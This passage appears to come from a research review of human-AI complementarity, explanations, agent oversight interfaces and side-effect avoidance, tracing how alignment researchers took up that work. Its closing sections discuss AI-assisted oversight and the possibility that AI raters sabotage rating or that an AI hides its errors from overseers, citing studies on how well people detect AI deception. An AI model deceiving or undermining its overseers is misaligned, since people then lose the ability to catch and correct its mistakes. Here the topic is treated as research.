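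In the cancer data, more than two thirds of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing a tenth of the 127 images, or about 13. Joint training cut the model's error rate on that group from 29% to zero, an improvement of only about four images, but the model made more errors where the pathologists were almost perfect. The method also learned from recorded answers, and nobody worked with the finished system. Its gains were largest for weak models, which can do well on some cases only by doing worse on others, and would probably shrink as models improve.

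### Explanations that persuade

When a person makes the final decision, it might help for the AI to explain its advice, since a bad reason could expose a bad answer. Several studies had reported that explanations made teams more accurate, but Bansal and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that in nearly all of them the AI was much better than the people and would have done better alone. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, the AI 87% and the team about 75%.

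They therefore chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people had been in a pilot:

| Task | Items | AI alone | People alone, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a beer review positive or negative? | 50 | 84% | 87% |
| Is a book review positive or negative? | 50 | 84% | 85% |
| Logic questions from the US law school entrance test | 20 | 65% | 67% |

The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, and most of these also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words supporting the AI's answer for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. A second version also gave reasons for the next most likely answer, and an "adaptive" version did so only when the AI's confidence was low. To test whether better explanations would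 help, one of the researchers picked out the most convincing passages in the reviews by hand. Workers on the reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't reach by copying the AI because it was right only 84% of the time.

Every type of team achieved complementary performance. On the beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence averaged 89%, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people working alone. They got two or three more answers right out of 50 than the AI did. Teams were about 20% more accurate than people alone on the logic questions but only 2% more accurate on the book reviews, where the AI was less often right on the items that people found hard.

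Adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve people's results, even when a researcher had written or selected the explanations. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because people accepted its advice more often in both cases. On the book reviews, explanations instead helped by about five points when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy to see.

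The adaptive explanations made people agree less with the AI when it was unsure, but their accuracy didn't improve. Doubting the AI helps only if the person can then find the right answer. Doubting it when it is unsure also does nothing about unknown unknowns, the confident errors that Lakkaraju and Kamar set out to find in 2016. The experiment provided little evidence about those, since only one of the AI's eight errors on each set of reviews came with above-median confidence. This also suggests why the explanations added so little, since the confidence score was already a warning sign for the other seven. A good explanation could help more with a system that was often confidently wrong.

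People's opinions were a poor guide to what helped. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked adaptive explanations found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The workers were laypeople doing low-stakes tasks, and the researchers had left out ambiguous reviews, so doctors reading scans might respond differently. Everyone saw the AI's answer before giving their own, which may have made independent thought harder. Bansal and colleagues suggest showing it afterwards, though this would be slower.

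### How often teams reach the higher bar

The 2021 study gave teams an unusually good chance of doing better together by matching the AI's accuracy to people's. To see what happens more generally, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, to allow comparison across tasks.

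On average, teams did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two partners, by 0.23. Teams beat both partners by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Two tasks from one experiment illustrate this. The AI was 73% accurate on both. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its every recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also judge better when to trust the AI. They found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected whether a team did better than both the person and the AI alone, which fits the 2021 result on explanations.

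Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The October 2026 results cover 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Teams beat people alone by 0.53. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, which supplied only 171 of the 1,955 results, teams fell short of the better partner by 0.35. The human checks on the agents' work were also small. Still, more capable AI has not made complementary performance the norm.

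Complementarity may become rarer as AI systems become more accurate. Suppose the AI in the earlier example got 99 of the 100 questions right and the person got 80, including the one the AI missed. The team would beat the AI only if the person chose correctly in all 21 disagreements. Better judgement about which answer to choose is unlikely to solve the problem in such cases.

Dividing the work is more promising. In the older experiments, both partners usually answered the whole question, and only three of the 106 gave them separate parts of a task in advance. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work did better by both standards. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone. This doesn't contradict the 2021 finding, because if the AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept its advice will raise their scores. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns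 as ideas to test in new experiments, since the studies differ in many other ways.

### From advice to agents

An agent that books travel or writes code takes many steps, and checking every one can take a person as much work as doing the task. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source interface built at AI Frontiers to study how people can stay in control with less effort. Kamar is one of its 20 authors. The user and the agent first agree on an editable plan. The user can then take over the web browser at any point, run several tasks at once, and save a plan that worked. The agent asks for help only when it needs a clarification or has tried other means and failed.

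A safeguard determines when the agent needs the user's permission to act. Developers mark each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling never does. A click might open a menu or buy a ticket, so a language model judges whether to ask the user first.

On 162 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, the agents completed 30.3% alone and 51.9% with a simulated user, which they asked for help in only 10% of tasks. The simulated user was a language model that could see a human-written plan for each task, and it gave away the answer in up to 6% of tasks. People working alone score about 92% on GAIA, so this team is far from complementary performance, and the argument for using it depends on saving people's time.

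In a second test, the simulated user had no plan but ran on o4-mini, a stronger model than the agents' GPT-4o, and the team scored 42.6%. Magentic-UI running on o4-mini with no user scored 42.5% on a different set of GAIA tasks. The sets aren't strictly comparable, but the team seems to have done about as well as its stronger member would have alone.

Twelve real users also tried the system for an hour each. They liked editing the plan, often to add personal preferences that no agent could have guessed. Some still accepted results they had reason to doubt. For example, one noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but trusted it anyway.

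*SocialReasoning-Bench*, which Microsoft Research published in May 2026, tests agents that deal with other people's agents while the user is away. Bansal is one of its nine authors, who thank Kamar for feedback and support. An agent schedules a meeting or negotiates a purchase, and is scored from 0 to 1 on the share of the available value it secures for its user. If a seller would accept $80 and the buyer would pay up to $100, a buyer's agent that agrees to $85 scores 0.75. A separate score compares the agent's steps with those of a careful negotiator, to distinguish skill from luck.

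The four models tested almost always completed the task, but in the purchases they gave away nearly all the available value. GPT-4.1 was careless and got a poor deal in 95% of purchases, while the three newer models mostly negotiated carefully and still got poor deals. The models did better at scheduling, where Gemini 3 Flash was careful and got a good outcome in 90% of cases. Telling the agents to push for the user's interests helped but did not close the gap.

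An agent's error boundary is harder to learn in these tasks than it was in the Marvin game. Marvin's partners learned where he failed because they got feedback after every round, but a user who sees only that the purchase went through may never find out that the seller would have taken less. Microsoft Research made the scheduling task easier than real life in one respect, by giving the agent an exact score for how much its user liked each time slot. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) uses both of the benchmark's tasks and four other negotiation settings to train small language models to bargain for the people they represent.

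## How others took up the work, and its standing in alignment research

Complementarity seems to have spread furthest of the three ideas, and alignment researchers now run their own experiments on it. Citation counts are only a rough measure of influence. Rankless' *Gagan Bansal*, a profile based on the open index OpenAlex, lists 239 citations by June 2026 for *Beyond Accuracy*, the 2019 study built around the Marvin game, and 50 for *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021), by Bansal, Kamar and three colleagues. Rankless' *Ece Kamar* lists about 1,700 citations for all 65 of her papers as of August 2025, but a third of those papers deal with crowdsourcing. Rankless also leaves out citations from papers that have not yet been cited themselves, so its counts are slow to reflect new interest.

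A citation count also doesn't show what the citing authors took from a paper. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) cites the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that explanations can make people rely on an AI too much. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiment among studies in which explanations or better interfaces made people rely on AI less. The DeepMind reading is closer to what the experiment found on two of its three tasks.

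Researchers in other fields have also cited the side-effect work. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) brought the problem to symbolic planning, where a program works out a sequence of actions from an explicit list of facts and of what each action changes. They cite the slack method, as well as Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar's point that an incomplete description of the world can cause side effects. However, they study side effects that come from incomplete goals instead, and they do not use the feedback or slack methods from Kamar's group.

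Klassen and colleagues measure harm by what a plan stops others from doing. In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't cross the oily squares. A beaver might want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon might want to reach a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a plan that includes cleaning blocks only one goal, though the raccoon has to change its planned path. The method requires someone to specify which goals the animals might have, but it doesn't require anyone to object to the oil.

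### Penalties for change, or feedback from people

Alignment researchers were working on side effects before Kamar's group published on them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues that shaped much of the field, listed them first among five problems. Its example was a robot that breaks a vase because nobody told it not to. The paper also explained that an obvious remedy, penalizing the robot for any change from the world's starting state, fails because the robot would also try to prevent changes caused by people or nature.

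Later methods kept the penalty but measured disruption differently. Their general form is

$$\text{score} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \times \text{disruption}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. In relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues published in 2019, disruption is the extent to which an action puts other states of the world out of reach, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. Breaking the vase rules out every future in which the vase is whole. Attainable utility preservation, from 2020, gives the agent a set of additional goals and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them.

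The advantage of these penalties over feedback is that nobody has to tell the agent that the vase matters. But the penalties don't take into account what people care about. A reachability penalty could punish throwing out a mouldy loaf, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but barely penalise splashing a pedestrian, who will be dry in an hour. A person who objects to the splash provides the missing information, but only for harms that the person notices and the agent's features can represent.

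Other methods fall in between. Zhang, Durfee and Singh have the agent treat every feature that people might care about as locked, and ask a person to unlock some if it can't otherwise do its task. Rohin Shah and colleagues assume that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit them, so a vase still standing in a busy room is evidence that somebody wants it intact. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, which is mainly a survey, compares the approaches:

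| Approach | What it needs beforehand | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | A baseline, and knowledge of which states lead to which | Ignores human preferences, depends heavily on the baseline, and is hard to use beyond small grids |
| Attainable utility | Additional goals, and features detailed enough to register a change | Misses changes that the agent's features leave out |
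| Locked features | A list of features that people might not want changed | Stops work if every route does harm |
| Preferences inferred from the surroundings | Knowledge of how the surroundings change | Surroundings that nobody has arranged to suit them |
| Feedback with a slack | A person who recognises harm, and features that predict it | Safety-critical harm, because the task comes first |

Schimpf and Fluri are more critical of the penalties in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, a post from the training programme AI Safety Camp. They argue that a method for real-world use should offer guarantees before the agent first acts there, work when the agent can't observe everything, and allow large beneficial changes. In their analysis, relative reachability, attainable utility and a related method called future tasks all fall short. For instance, an aligned system might have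 to act drastically to stop a dangerous one, and a penalty on all large changes would discourage this. They support these claims with arguments and ran no experiments.

Schimpf and Fluri mention human feedback and environment shaping among about ten approaches, but analyse only three others, which they considered the state of the art. The slack method would probably do badly on their first two requirements, because it guarantees a level of task performance rather than safety, and works less well when the agent can't observe what the damage depends on. It is more likely to meet the third, because its penalties come from people, who can object to one large change and welcome another.

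### Missing knowledge or wrong values

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar argue that side effects don't require misaligned values. They give the example of driverless cars in Boston that stopped because seagulls were standing in the road. Everyone wanted the cars to follow the rule against hitting obstacles, but the cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward and startle the birds into moving. Their developers later added it.

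One test of the argument is whether the missing fact alone would change the behaviour. It would in the seagull case, since a car whose goal is to arrive without hitting anything will edge forward once its model predicts that gulls fly away. But in the puddle example, which the three researchers use throughout, a car that minimises travel time will drive through the puddle even if its model predicts exactly who will get wet, because nothing in its objective counts against that. The learned penalty they proposed as a remedy in 2020 changes the objective. They could reply that the car lacked knowledge of what people want, but much of alignment research is about supplying that knowledge. The seagull case also fits their definition a little awkwardly, since a car stuck behind a bird has failed at its task.

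Their stronger argument is that if every road to the destination has puddles, even a car with perfect values may have to splash someone, and a user who understands this may accept it. Within the alignment field, Schimpf and Fluri similarly argue that even a perfectly aligned system will cause side effects, because it can't foresee everything its actions will do. So a side effect is not proof of misaligned values, although many side effects do come from objectives that leave something out.

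The three researchers also want non-catastrophic harm to get more attention. They write that developers generally design and test for catastrophic failures before release, while milder ones happen more often and get overlooked, particularly when the only remedy is to withdraw the product. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house.

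They are probably right about frequency, but their claim about testing is weaker, and one of their own cases counts against it. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a danger discovered only after the product reached Asia. Testing that missed this could also miss more serious dangers. Schimpf and Fluri note more generally that no development environment contains everything in the real world. An agent can also learn more from mild harm than from catastrophe. A robot can do better after its owner complains about a dirty rug, but learning from complaints works only if the early mistakes are survivable.

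### Reception among alignment researchers

Rohin Shah summarised the survey, which includes his own method, for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research. He called it a "canonical" point that side effects arise because an agent's model lacks something, which suggests that Kamar's starting premise was already familiar to his readers. He also reported that the field has no principled way to trade off a task against its side effects, although the survey describes one attempt, the slack method. He gave his opinion of several other papers in that issue but not of this one, perhaps only because he had nothing to add.

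Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics often have little contact with each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from the two fields, drawn from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83% of collaborations were within one field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two.

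This is only indirect evidence about Kamar's group. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship rather than citations because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence. The twelve conferences they studied also don't include CHI, HCOMP or IJCAI, where her group published some of its main papers on teams and side effects. Much of that work is human-computer interaction research and doesn't fit neatly into either camp.

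### Complementarity as a tool for oversight

The influence is easier to trace in research on oversight, where people judge an AI's outputs to train or monitor it. As outputs become longer and harder to check, people need an AI's help to judge them, and must know when to trust that help. Jain and colleagues call this kind of oversight "fundamentally an HCI problem", where HCI stands for human-computer interaction.

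They tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, which raters judged for accuracy. An AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the web pages and quotations that the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, about 70 more correct judgments than the AI made alone.

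Showing the AI's verdict with its reasoning or confidence made people less accurate on the sentences it got wrong. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Some of the final gain may come from practice, because that round was open to earlier participants. In a later round, with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. The researchers also chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

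The DeepMind paper builds partly on Bansal's work. Jain and colleagues cite the 2021 experiment for the term "complementary team performance" and for the problem of over-reliance. Their way of dividing cases between people and AI comes from a separate literature on learning to defer, including a 2020 paper by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag. Mozannar later worked with Bansal and Kamar on Magentic-UI. Xu and colleagues cite the joint training method of Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, but divide cases by confidence. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues trace the idea of complementarity to other researchers, Steyvers and Hemmer, and cite Bansal's experiment on the effect of explanations.

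Rishub Jain was joint first author on the DeepMind paper and led both 2026 studies, so this uptake is narrower than three papers might suggest.

### Overseers who miss errors, and AI that might hide them

Alignment researchers have a good reason to give Kamar's work limited weight. The blind-spot and side-effect methods depend on an oracle who can recognise errors and an AI that does not hide them. Much of alignment research concerns systems that may outperform and deceive their overseers. Jain and colleagues themselves warn that future AI raters might sabotage the rating process.

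The two studies from 2026 test how well people judge deception. Xu and colleagues took questions on which GPT-5-mini was unsure, had the model split them into parts, and gave people the parts on which it was least confident. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but did not raise it on three sets of deception tasks. The researchers suspect that the model split the questions by the topic of the conversation, which didn't help people decide whether an AI was being deceptive. They tested only 191 questions in all, so the results for individual tasks are imprecise.

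Shi and colleagues used 3,957 items, including tasks on spotting lies by an AI and unsafe plans by an agent. Let $\Omega$ be the share of items that only the people got right, and $R$ the share that only the AI got right. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would beat the better partner by

$$\min(\Omega, R)$$

With Anthropic's Sonnet as the AI, $\Omega$ was 12.7% and $R$ was 15.5%. Choosing perfectly between the two partners would raise accuracy from 65.3% for the AI alone to 78.0%. The deception tests were among those where people could add a relatively large amount. But the researchers found no reliable way to choose. They tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and partners, and even when they picked the best rule for each one afterwards, average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the better partner.

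Help from the AI seemed to make people worse at catching its mistakes. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, groups of three unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time. Groups who saw the model's three most likely answers were right only 20.6% of the time, though overall accuracy hardly changed. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the drop. Still, these assistants were meant to help, and one trying to hide its errors would presumably do more damage.

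The same results are also the best argument that this work matters for alignment. If people can oversee advanced AI only with an AI's help, they have to know when that help is wrong, and Shi's raters appear to have had the same trouble with this as Bansal's participants in 2021. Xu and colleagues couldn't divide cases well by confidence because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right, which is the problem of unknown unknowns again. A second AI can't simply replace the person either, because in Shi's study the errors of Sonnet and Gemini correlated at 0.60 with each other but only 0.41 with people's errors.

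Kamar's group identified these problems early and measured them on simple tasks, but its methods were not designed for an AI that misleads people on purpose. Unlike Marvin, such an AI might not fail in a pattern its overseers could learn.
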